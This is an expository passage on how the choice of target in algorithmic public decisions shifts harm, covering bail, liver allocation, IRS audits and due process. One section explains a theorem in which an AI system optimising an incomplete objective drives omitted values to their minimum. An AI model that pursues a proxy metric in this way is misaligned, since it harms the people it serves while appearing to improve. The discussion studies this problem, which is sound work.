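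### What people would give up to avoid jail

How many people should be detained before trial depends on how much harm a day in jail does. American constitutional law allows pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty, but it doesn't explain how to weigh them. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to measure both on one scale. They asked survey respondents to imagine themselves as both a detainee and a crime victim and to say, for example, how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a burglary.

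The median respondent rated one day in jail as equal to a burglary, three days as equal to a robbery, and a month as equal to an aggravated assault. The answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class. People who had been to jail or been the victim of a crime gave similar answers to everyone else.

These valuations make it very hard to justify detention by the crime it prevents. A month in jail would have to prevent, on average, one serious assault for each person detained. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5 percent chance of re-arrest for a violent offence within a month. Jailing forty of them for a month would prevent one such re-arrest on average and, on the survey's scale, do as much harm as forty aggravated assaults.

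Re-arrest understates offending, so the true ratio is less extreme. Victims report about two in five violent crimes, and police make an arrest in roughly half of the aggravated assaults they record. If about one offence in five leads to an arrest, the 2.5 percent becomes 12.5 percent, and the court would have to jail eight people to prevent one violent offence. This correction is rough, but it would have to be eight times larger before jailing one person prevented one violent offence.

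There are better reasons to doubt the survey's estimates. Respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and people who picture their first night in jail may overestimate how bad the thirtieth would be. The survey also left out wider effects, such as fear in a neighbourhood and the cost of running jails. Stevenson and Mayson expect some of these effects to count in favour of detention and others against it. Another objection is that a person under arrest shouldn't count equally with a victim, because the arrested person has probably done something to create the risk. Stevenson and Mayson reply that this is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, but they admit that the intuition is strong. They suspect it explains much of current practice, in which almost 500,000 people are in jail awaiting trial on a given day.

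A single median value would count a day in jail equally for each of the three defendants, so a court that adopted it would not single out people with little to lose. The court would still rank defendants by risk, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model does, but it would detain far fewer of them. But the survey can't supply the value for New York, because it compared jail with crime and did not cover missed court dates.

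### A theorem about incomplete objectives

The damage in these examples is limited because a court can only choose whom to detain. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked how much damage a system can do when it has more freedom and keeps optimising.

Their model describes the world by L attributes, each of which people want more of. The list of their values is the state s = (s₁, …, s_L), and U(s) is how good that state is for the people the system is supposed to serve. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute also has a floor bᵢ below which it can't fall. The designers give the system an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The system then does the following:

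maximise Ũ(s_J), subject to C(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i

Here s_J is the part of the state that the objective includes. The first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out will be at its minimum. If one of them were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher.

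This needn't be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The second result gives the conditions for a disaster. For any level of total value u, however low, optimising the objective to the limit will push the total to u or below if the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for every u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a *compact* set. Loosely, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

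The proof uses the same kind of swap. Among all possible states worth at least u, one scores highest on the objective. Moving a little from an omitted attribute to one in the objective raises the score further, so the new state must be worth less than u. Because the system seeks the highest score, it will also end up in a state worth less than u.

Diminishing returns are the main reason a real problem would satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but optimise only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

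Their formulas also fit a benefits office with 100 staff hours a week and four tasks, say recovering overpayments, correcting underpayments, answering calls and reviewing disputed cases. Suppose the value of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, and the objective counts only recovery. If the office starts with 4 hours on recovery and 32 on each of the others, the total value is 2 + 3 × 5.66, or about 19. Moving hours into recovery raises the total until each task has 25 hours and the total is 20. Each further hour moved lowers the total, which falls to 10 when all 100 hours go to recovery. The value of recovery rises from 2 to 5 to 10 over the same changes, so a manager watching only that figure would see steady improvement.

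Some of the model's conditions fit a real agency better than others. A fixed budget forces trade-offs if the agency is using all of it, but an office that wastes staff time can improve on its target without taking anything from other work. Some goals also support each other, as when accurate payments reduce complaints. The model excludes this because every improvement in it uses up resources. Diminishing returns are a reasonable assumption for most public services.

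The requirement of a very low floor is much less likely to hold. The office can't spend less than zero hours answering calls, and the law may require more than zero. In the example, neglect could halve the total value but couldn't make it fall without limit. The floor may be lower for harms outside the budget, since a family that wrongly loses its benefits can also lose its home.

The theorem also assumes that the system keeps optimising one unchanging objective and controls everything that matters. A model that puts 100 tenants on a list for rental assistance can't reassign the county's staff. Managers could do so if their bosses judged them on the model's target, but courts, staff and voters would resist long before the managers reached the limit. U also stands for the preferences of one person or a group that agrees, and a public agency seldom serves either. The theorem gives an agency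 good reason to expect that pressure to meet the target will harm an omitted value, but not that the harm will be unlimited.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly a system optimises. The paper itself examines two remedies. The first is to prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes at all, so that a suitably chosen objective can't mislead it. In the benefits office, though, protecting the other tasks' hours would also have blocked the helpful move from 19 to 20. The second is for people to keep revising the objective so that it always includes the attributes where improvement is currently worth most. Each revision then improves things as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in.

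### Five years of life after a liver transplant

Britain's system for allocating donated livers shows how slow such revisions can be. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Livers had previously been offered to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients mainly by need. The new scheme offers livers from donors who died of brain injury, about half of all donated livers, to named patients across the country.

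Officials considered three possible goals, as the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains. They could put the sickest people first, or the people who would live longest after a transplant, or the people whose lives a transplant would extend the most. They chose the third, which balances the other two. For each available liver, a computer calculates every matching patient's Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as follows:

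score = estimated five-year survival with this liver − estimated five-year survival on the waiting list

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Patients with some rarer conditions follow a separate route, based on waiting time.

Nothing after the fifth year affects the score. In an invented example, a 60-year-old has an 80 percent chance of being alive in five years with a transplant and 20 percent without, while a 30-year-old has 90 percent with one and 50 percent without. The transplant improves the older patient's chance by 60 points and the younger patient's by 40, so the older patient ranks first. If they survive the five years, the older patient can expect another 12 years and the younger another 35. Beyond the fifth year, then, the transplant adds 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 expected years for the older patient and 0.4 × 35 = 14 for the younger. This pattern can arise when a younger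 patient is more likely to survive the next few years without a transplant.

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) found in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients. In their modelling, older patients who were not ill enough to join the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. This suggests that the weight the survival formulas give to age itself is a problem, in addition to the five-year limit.

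Seven patient groups raised both problems in a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The groups explain that the designers used a five-year period because they lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme. By Laufer and colleagues' definitions, that choice was hardly careless, and nobody hid it. The groups argue that the longer-term data now exist.

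They also want the score to include quality of life, which a longer time limit would not capture. One patient who waited more than three years became too ill to work or do anything except nap on the sofa, and said, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Such a patient can have a low score because they are likely to survive.

The scheme's defenders point to its results. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page lists the aims as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the list fell, that survival after transplants did not worsen, and that officials investigate signs that a group is losing out. Attia and colleagues also found fewer short-term deaths on the list and more equal death rates across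 age groups. Someone who thinks older patients were dying unnecessarily under the old rules could reasonably call that fairer.

Later figures are more mixed. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025). Since then the annual figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent. Survival one year after a transplant hasn't changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, making the comparison harder. All of these outcomes fall within the first few years, so they don't resolve the complaint about the years that the score leaves out. If the aim is more years of life, the defenders would need to show what happens to recipients over decades.

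Officials have revised the scheme, though not its time limit. They updated the survival formulas in October 2022, and in May 2023 they removed the effect of whether a patient was already in hospital. A committee then reviewed the whole scheme. PSC Support's second response, *NLOS* (2025), reports that the committee's draft linked the long waits of the charity's patients to the weighting of age. The draft recommended that a revised scheme measure need partly by quality of life, let patients appeal, and not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also found that officials had still not made some changes they had agreed on more than five years earlier.

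The score doesn't cover livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, and transplant centres still choose who receives them. PSC Support says this discretion has shortened the wait for some patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis. It wants centres to keep that discretion until a new national scheme has proved fair.

In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that its recommendations would move to implementation, so any replacement for the score would come in 2026 or later. Ian Rowe, one of the two people he named to lead the implementation, had co-written the study by Attia and colleagues.

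## How the choice of target decides who bears the burden

The score for donated livers moved transplants from younger patients to older ones. Tax audits show this kind of shift more clearly, because researchers have applied several targets to the same American tax returns and compared who would be audited under each one.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits well under 1 percent of individual returns a year. In some audits, the IRS sends a letter asking for proof that a child lives with the taxpayer. In others, an examiner goes through a business's books. Both kinds take time and cause worry. The IRS also typically freezes a low earner's refund during an audit, and some low earners need that money for rent.

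Two ideas of fairness apply here. *Horizontal equity* means treating people in similar circumstances alike, so two people who underpaid by the same amount should face the same risk of an audit. *Vertical equity* means adjusting treatment appropriately for differences in people's circumstances, such as income.

### Three ways to rank the same returns

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses about 71,900 tax returns that the IRS picked at random between 2010 and 2014 and checked line by line. Random selection avoids a problem with ordinary audit records, which cover only returns that the IRS already suspected, much as court records show outcomes only for defendants whom judges released.

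In the sample, the share of people who understated their tax by at least $200 rose with income, and the average amount understated was highest in the top tenth of earners. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 more often than people in any higher tenth.

Let dᵢ be the tax that person i owes minus the tax they reported, xᵢ the information the IRS has about them, and cᵢ the cost of auditing them. The IRS could rank people by any of these:

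- the probability of misreporting, P(dᵢ > $200 | xᵢ)
- the expected amount misreported, E(dᵢ | xᵢ)
- the expected return per dollar of audit cost, E(dᵢ | xᵢ) / cᵢ

Three invented taxpayers show how much the choice matters.

| Taxpayer | Chance of misreporting | Average amount if so | Expected amount | Cost of audit | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earner claiming a tax credit | 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 | $20 | $50 |
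| Middle earner | 90% | $800 | $720 | $60 | $12 |
| High earner with a business | 60% | $20,000 | $12,000 | $800 | $15 |

On the same facts, the middle earner ranks first by probability, the high earner by expected amount, and the low earner by return per dollar.

Black and colleagues found much the same pattern in the real returns. They held the audit rate at 0.644 percent of taxpayers, the average for those years, and trained two flexible kinds of model on each of the first two targets. The models that predicted the probability of misreporting mostly selected taxpayers in the middle of the income range, and one selected nobody from the top fifth. Their audits would have assessed an average of about $3.6 billion a year in unpaid tax. The models that predicted the amount of misreporting selected far more high earners, and their audits would have assessed about $10 billion a year.

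With a yes-or-no label, a $300 error counts the same as a $300,000 error, so the model gives the highest rank to the people whose errors it can predict with the most certainty. High earners misreport more often, but their returns are harder to predict. A person can therefore rank higher just because their errors are easier to predict.

More accurate models made this problem worse. Black and colleagues also tried a simple statistical method similar to the one the IRS has historically used. It predicted the probability of misreporting less accurately, and 12.8 percent of its audits found nothing substantial, compared with about 4 percent for the flexible models. But it would have assessed $6.1 billion, and its audit rates rose roughly with income. As with the benefits office that maximised dollars recovered, optimising the target more effectively worsened something else the agency cared about.

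Predicting the amount also raised the share of audits that found nothing, to between 20 and 23 percent. In a simulation with 1,125,000 audits, at least 225,000 people would be audited despite having reported their tax more or less correctly, compared with fewer than 50,000 under the flexible probability models. An official who cares most about leaving honest people alone has a reason to prefer the probability target, even though it brings in less money and selects fewer rich people.

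### Making audit rates rise with income

The IRS could also keep the probability target and add a constraint. Black and colleagues required that no tenth of the income range have a lower audit rate than the tenth below it. They treat this constraint as one possible version of vertical equity. It fits the finding that misreporting rises with income, and it reflects that the same loss of time or money usually hurts a poor person more.

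The constraint reduced assessed revenue only slightly, from $3.05 billion to $3 billion, and raised the share of audits that found nothing from 3.5 to 4 percent. But the audit rate was the same for every income tenth from the fourth upwards. The model's surest cases were still in the fourth tenth, so higher earners received only as many audits as the rule required. Changing the target to the expected amount made audit rates rise almost steadily with income and more than tripled the revenue.

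Standard fairness techniques did worse than either. One requires that people who misreport face the same chance of selection at every income level. When the researchers built it into the model's training, revenue fell to $0.69 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners. This is partly because such techniques adjust predictions for everyone, while the IRS audits only the top 0.644 percent of the ranking.

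The rule about rising audit rates also depends on reported income, because the IRS learns people's true income only by auditing them. Someone who hides most of their earnings counts as poor, so the rule can shield people whom an audit would show to be well off. The random sample probably also understates evasion by high earners, because even line-by-line audits miss some of it.

### Return on each dollar of audit cost

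An agency with a fixed budget may find the third objective the most natural. In the invented example, an IRS with $800 to spend can audit the high earner and expect $12,000, or audit 40 people like the low earner and expect $40,000. Ranking people by return per dollar and working down the list until the money runs out gives the largest total.

When Black and colleagues applied this rule with a budget of $125 million, audits fell almost entirely on low earners. It made little difference whether the model predicted probabilities or amounts. Auditing people in the top tenth of earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which outweighed the differences in what people owed.

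The IRS's own choices account for some of the cost difference. It conducts most audits of low earners by mail and sends examiners to many of the high earners it audits. It also keeps costs down by counting an unanswered letter as noncompliance. Ranking taxpayers by return per dollar treats the costs that result from these choices as fixed facts about the taxpayers.

In the simulation, audits chosen by the rule would have assessed about $21 billion, twice as much as audits that targeted the expected amount, for a quarter of the cost. The $21 billion is probably too high, because the estimates of unpaid tax come from line-by-line audits, while the estimates of cost come from ordinary ones, many of which consist of a letter about a single credit. These cheaper audits wouldn't find everything that a line-by-line audit finds.

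The calculation also counts only the IRS's costs. Suppose the audit costs the low earner in the table $500 in lost time and late fees, and the high earner $5,000 in accountants' bills. The return per dollar of total cost is $1,000 / $520, or about $1.90, for the low earner and $12,000 / $5,800, or about $2.10, for the high earner, who now ranks first. These amounts are invented, but the cost to taxpayers is an omitted payoff, as in the bail example, and including it could change who gets audited.

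### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

The IRS does not collect information on race, and its audit selection software does not use it. But Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018.

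Since nobody had recorded the taxpayers' race, the researchers estimated the probability that each person was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Call this probability bᵢ, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the IRS audited person i and 0 if it did not. One estimate of the audit rate for Black taxpayers is a weighted average:

Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Someone with a 70 percent probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a person in the average for Black taxpayers and as 0.3 of a person in the average for everyone else. The method gives audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for everyone else, a ratio of 2.9. It understates the difference if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with similar names and neighbourhoods, because the weighting mixes the two groups.

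The second method fits a straight line to the relationship between bᵢ and the audit rate, then compares the line's values at bᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = 1. This gives the ratio of 4.7. It overstates the difference if people with a high bᵢ are audited more whatever their actual race, for example because they have lower incomes. To check both methods, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Each method erred in the expected direction, so the true ratio probably lies between the two estimates.

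Around 70 percent of the overall gap comes from different audit rates among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. The credit supports low and middle earners and pays more to those with children. It is refundable, meaning that the government pays it even to someone who owes no tax. By the more cautious estimate, the IRS audited 3 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of the others. Black taxpayers are also more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap.

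This was a failure of horizontal equity. When Elzayn and colleagues grouped claimants by how much tax they had underreported, Black claimants had a higher audit rate than non-Black claimants in every group.

### Overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax

The IRS keeps the details of its software confidential, but public documents describe its main programme for auditing these claimants as a search for people who don't qualify for refundable credits. Elzayn and colleagues tested what would happen if the IRS looked for all underreported tax instead. They ranked the claimants in the random sample by each target and selected the top 1.45 percent, the actual audit rate. They did this first with the true amounts and then with a model's predictions. The table shows the share of each group that the IRS would have audited.

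| Target | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the pattern because the two targets pick up different mistakes. Large credit overclaims usually involve a child. The child must be related to the taxpayer in one of several ways and live with them for more than half the year. Someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child. Auditors found errors involving dependents on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues point to lower marriage rates among Black Americans,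 combined with these rules, as a possible explanation, but they did not try to establish the cause.

The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from unreported business income. Some claimants earn a lot from a business but report so little that they appear to qualify for the credit. The credit was worth at most $6,143 in 2014, which limited how much a person could overclaim, but unreported income has no such limit. Among Black claimants, 0.05 percent were in the top 1 percent of those who underreported business income, compared with about 0.2 percent of other claimants.

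When returns were selected using the true amounts, 80 percent of those selected for overclaimed credits had an error about a dependent, and 27 percent underreported business income. Of those selected for all underreported tax, 27 percent had an error about a dependent, and 86 percent underreported business income.

The target explains only part of the gap in audit rates. The actual gap is almost 2 percentage points, but targeting the true amounts of overclaimed credits would produce a gap of only 1.1 points. Uneven prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS checks claims against birth records, and the records for children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack information about the father. Better data could reduce that part of the gap, but a perfect model of overclaimed credits would still select Black claimants at almost twice the rate of others.

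An official could defend the IRS's target by arguing that the government should first stop paying out money it doesn't owe. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the IRS's improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The heavy auditing of claimants began with a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement to protect the credit's funding.

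A dollar of unpaid tax costs the Treasury as much as a dollar of overpaid credit. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress requires the IRS to measure improper payments, which means auditing some claimants at random, but does not require it to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax. Anyone who wants to prioritize them therefore needs a reason other than revenue, such as protecting public support for the credit, and should weigh that reason against the unequal burden.

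### What the fairer target costs

Auditing business income takes more skill and time than checking where a child lives. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues found that targeting all underreported tax would raise the share of audits that involve substantial business income from 3 percent to 93 percent. By those figures, the average cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to about $345.

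Among the returns that the predictive models selected, mean underreporting was $10,164 with the broader target and $5,952 with the credit target. With the broader target, the IRS would therefore spend about $312 more on each audit and find about $4,200 more. If its budget can grow, the change would recover many times its added cost.

If the budget is fixed, the credit target does better on the same figures. It finds about $178 for each dollar of audit cost, compared with about $29 for the broader target, under which the IRS could afford only about a tenth as many audits of claimants. These ratios are rough, because they again combine amounts from thorough audits with the costs of ordinary ones. But they help explain why an agency short of money might keep sending letters about children even after it knew about the racial gap.

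Other goals that sound neutral can have a similar effect. In an earlier version of their paper, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) found that trying to minimise audits that find nothing also tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers, as did limiting the number of complex returns the IRS could select.

### What the IRS changed

The IRS began responding within months of the study's first version. In a September 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings and promised to cut postal audits of refundable credits substantially. It had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live and was preparing to pilot two other ways of selecting returns.

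The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, reviewed the agency's progress in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The division responsible for most audits of the credit started 183,607 of them in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, a fall of 53 percent. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model. One pilot used machine learning to look for ineligible claims. The other looked for false business expenses, to test the finding that more complex audits would bring in more money and reduce the racial gap.

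Neither pilot had produced results when TIGTA published its report in May 2025, and the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the gap. IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, a principle called horizontal equity. But the IRS evaluates its audits by the dollars assessed, the revenue protected and the share of audits that find nothing, and none of these measures would show whether it was meeting that standard. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

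A more efficient search for money may still help. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) explains that the IRS used to take a fixed number of cases from one stream of returns, even though people who file late in the season differ from early filers. It now selects the most productive cases as they arrive. Whether this reduces the gap depends on what the IRS counts as productive.

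Since then the IRS has lost much of the capacity that the broader target would require. Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025, while the IRS lost thousands of employees, including auditors, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. With fewer skilled examiners and a rising rate of improper payments, the IRS has more reason to return to cheap audits of credit claims, though this is an inference from its incentives, not an announced policy. The agency is also using AI much more widely. A September report found hundreds of uses, some of which the IRS had not yet assessed for risk, according to Cohn (2026) in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

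### Gaps and ratios when places run short

Whether a fall in audits reduces the racial disparity depends partly on whether the disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the IRS had halved its audits of the credit without changing how it chose them. The audit rate would have fallen from 3 percent to 1.5 percent for Black claimants and from 1.04 percent to 0.52 percent for others. The difference would have halved, from almost 2 percentage points to about 1, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

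Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, studied how these two measures behave when an agency ranks people for something scarce, such as housing. In their basic model, the agency sorts people into priority classes and serves the top class first. If it runs out partway through a class, everyone in that class has an equal chance. With B places, a class of n people, and h people in the classes above it, each person's chance is:

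- 1, if B is at least h + n
- (B − h) / n, if B is between h and h + n
- 0, if B is no more than h

A group's overall chance of getting a place is the average of its members' chances. In a simple example, an agency has two priority classes of 100 people each. Group X has 80 members in the first class and 20 in the second, while group Y has 20 in the first and 80 in the second. With 150 places, the agency serves all of the first class and half of the second. Group X gets 80 + 10 = 90 places for its 100 members, and group Y gets 20 + 40 = 60. The table shows what happens as the number of places falls.

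| Places | Group X served | Group Y served | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 1.5 |
| 100 | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 4 |
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 4 |

Cutting the number of places from 150 to 50 leaves the gap at 30 points, but members of group X go from being one and a half times as likely to get a place to being four times as likely. An official who watches only the gap would miss this change. A further cut to 25 places would halve the gap to 15 points and leave the ratio at 4. The ranking stays the same throughout, and the agency never looks at anyone's group.

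Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at the gap between two groups' rates, while applicants experience the ratio. They illustrate this with shelter data from a large North American city, where refugees are more likely than other homeless people to be in families. If the city ranked families ahead of single adults and had housing for 5 percent of people, it would house 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of the others. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugees would be 26 percent more likely to get housing. The claim about what applicants experience is plausible, but Moon and Guha did not test it with applicants.

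The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the example with groups X and Y, when there are 150 places, 10 percent of group X and 40 percent of group Y go without, so members of group Y are four times as likely to be refused. With 50 places, 60 percent and 90 percent go without, a ratio of 1.5. Scarcity therefore makes the groups look more equal if the auditor compares refusal rates, but less equal if the auditor compares success rates. Publishing each group's rate and the number of places lets readers calculate all of these measures.

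An agency can reduce the effect by giving each class a fixed share of the places. If the first class gets 70 percent of 50 places and the second gets 30 percent, the agency serves 31 members of group X and 19 of group Y, and the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.6. In Moon and Guha's shelter example, the same shares cut the refugees' advantage from 26 percent to 13 percent.

This means passing over people ranked first. Fifteen places go to the second class, so 65 people in the first class go without instead of 50. If the ranking reflects need accurately, those 15 extra refusals are a serious harm. But if it is based on a target like past health spending, which understates some people's needs, the people in the second class may need the places just as much.

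## Due process and other values that are not outcomes

However the IRS ranks the people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, it usually starts an audit with a letter that lists the documents it wants and gives the claimant 30 days to reply. The IRS may pick the right person to audit and still treat that person unfairly from then on.

### What due process requires

The U.S. Constitution forbids governments to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and American courts count many benefits promised by statute as property. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, puts the core of the idea briefly. Someone facing a serious loss, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote, must have "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it." The encyclopedia article *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil* describes the wider ideal as reason, voice and dignity.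 For a benefits office, it comes down to four duties:

- *notice*: telling people what the office plans to do, and on what evidence, early enough for them to respond
- *reasons*: explaining which rule and which facts led to the decision
- *a chance to answer*: letting people correct the facts or dispute the rule
- *an impartial decider*: giving the decision to someone with no stake in the result

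The duty to be impartial bears directly on the choice of objective. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case earned a fee only if he found the defendant guilty. A system built to maximise dollars recovered has a similar bias, because its score rises when it finds a debt and stays the same when it clears someone.

### Why a target does not record it

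There is a short argument that no improvement in prediction can secure due process:

1. A target variable records what happens after a decision.
2. Due process concerns how officials reach the decision.
3. Two procedures can therefore score the same on the target and differ in due process.
4. So better prediction of the target cannot secure due process.

Suppose two offices each stop the same 800 incorrect claims. One office writes to each person first, explains the problem and has an official read the replies. The other stops the money, and people find out when their cards are declined. If the target is "incorrect claim", both offices score the same 800 correct decisions.

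The first premise needs correcting, because a claim is already correct or incorrect when the office decides, so a target that records whether it is incorrect doesn't record a later event. That target still describes the claim rather than the office's conduct, and re-arrest, a return to a shelter and underreported tax don't describe official conduct either. A child's removal from home does record an official decision, but it doesn't show whether the parents had a chance to respond. An agency could record its own conduct and use that as a target, but treating procedural duties as outcomes to maximise creates other problems.

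The second premise is close to a definition, and few people would deny it. A critic might instead argue that procedure is valuable only for the correct decisions it produces. If so, a sufficiently accurate model would deliver everything that procedure is for, and the conclusion would be unimportant even if it were true. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about whether procedure has value of its own.

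The third premise requires only that two procedures *can* score the same. In practice their scores will often differ, because a person who has a chance to answer may prove the office wrong. A target that records the truth will capture some of that benefit, but one that records the office's own findings can give the worse procedure a higher score, as the American tax audits will show.

Even with these repairs, the argument proves only that due process requires more than accurate prediction. A better model can still help, because officials who use it can accuse fewer innocent people and have more time to hear the remaining cases.

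### Procedure as protection against error

On the *instrumental view*, procedure matters because it prevents mistakes. The best-known statement of this view in American law is *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge's disability payments stopped after a state agency decided he was no longer disabled. He could have a hearing afterwards, but people in his position waited more than a year after their payments stopped for a decision from a hearing. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his payments stopped.

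The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

One can write the test roughly as a formula. Let V be the harm of a wrongful cut-off, d the amount by which a hearing lowers the chance of one, and C the cost of a hearing. The safeguard is due if

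d × V > C

Suppose a wrongful cut-off does $4,000 of harm and a hearing costs $150. If the office is wrong in 10 percent of cases and hearings would catch half of its mistakes, then d, the share of cases in which a hearing corrects a mistake, is 0.05. Each hearing is worth $200 on average, which is more than it costs, so the office should hold them. If a new model reduces the error rate to 4 percent, each hearing is worth only $80, and the office can stop holding them. On this view, more accurate prediction reduces how much process people are owed.

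The Court's reasoning about Eldridge followed this pattern, though it didn't write a formula and said that financial cost alone doesn't settle the matter. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before an agency stopped someone's welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on and the decision often depended on whether a witness was believable. Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, and decisions about them rest mostly on medical reports. The Court concluded that the typical claimant had less to lose and that an oral hearing would correct fewer mistakes. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called it speculative to say that claimants had less to lose. After Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

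The two sides also disagreed about the error rate, much as people now disagree about the accuracy of models. Officials reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions that claimants appealed after a first reconsideration. As a share of all cut-offs, reversals came to 12.2 percent, or 3.3 percent excluding those at the reconsideration stage, which was quicker. Using either of the lower figures as an error rate means assuming that every unappealed cut-off was correct. The Court considered the figures relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal might reflect that evidence rather than a careless first decision.

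*Mathews v. Eldridge* gives only limited support to an agency that wants to replace its procedures with an accurate model. Eldridge lost his claim to a hearing before his benefits stopped, but the rules already required the agency, before stopping payments, to tell claimants that it might do so, summarise the evidence, let a representative see the file and accept a written reply. The Court relied on those steps when it found the procedure adequate.

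The Court also wrote that procedural rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." This argument is weak if the exceptions are predictable. A model that is wrong about 4 percent of all claimants might be wrong about 20 percent of those with irregular work. Hearings would be well worth their cost for that group, but the average error rate would not show it.

### An oracle that gives no reasons

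Soon after the ruling, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw raised a deeper objection in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*. He argued that the three factors emphasise technique and neglect questions of value, and he wanted the Court to consider the competing theories of what due process is for. In later work, including his book *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985), he developed a *dignitary view* that a procedure should be judged partly by whether it treats people as self-respecting agents, apart from how many errors it prevents. The encyclopedia article *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* similarly objects that the test counts material costs and benefits but leaves out what fair procedure does for people's sense of themselves.

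In a thought experiment that distinguishes the two views, an oracle knows every fact about every claimant and never misapplies a rule. It stops a woman's benefit because she no longer qualifies, but tells her only that her payments have ended.

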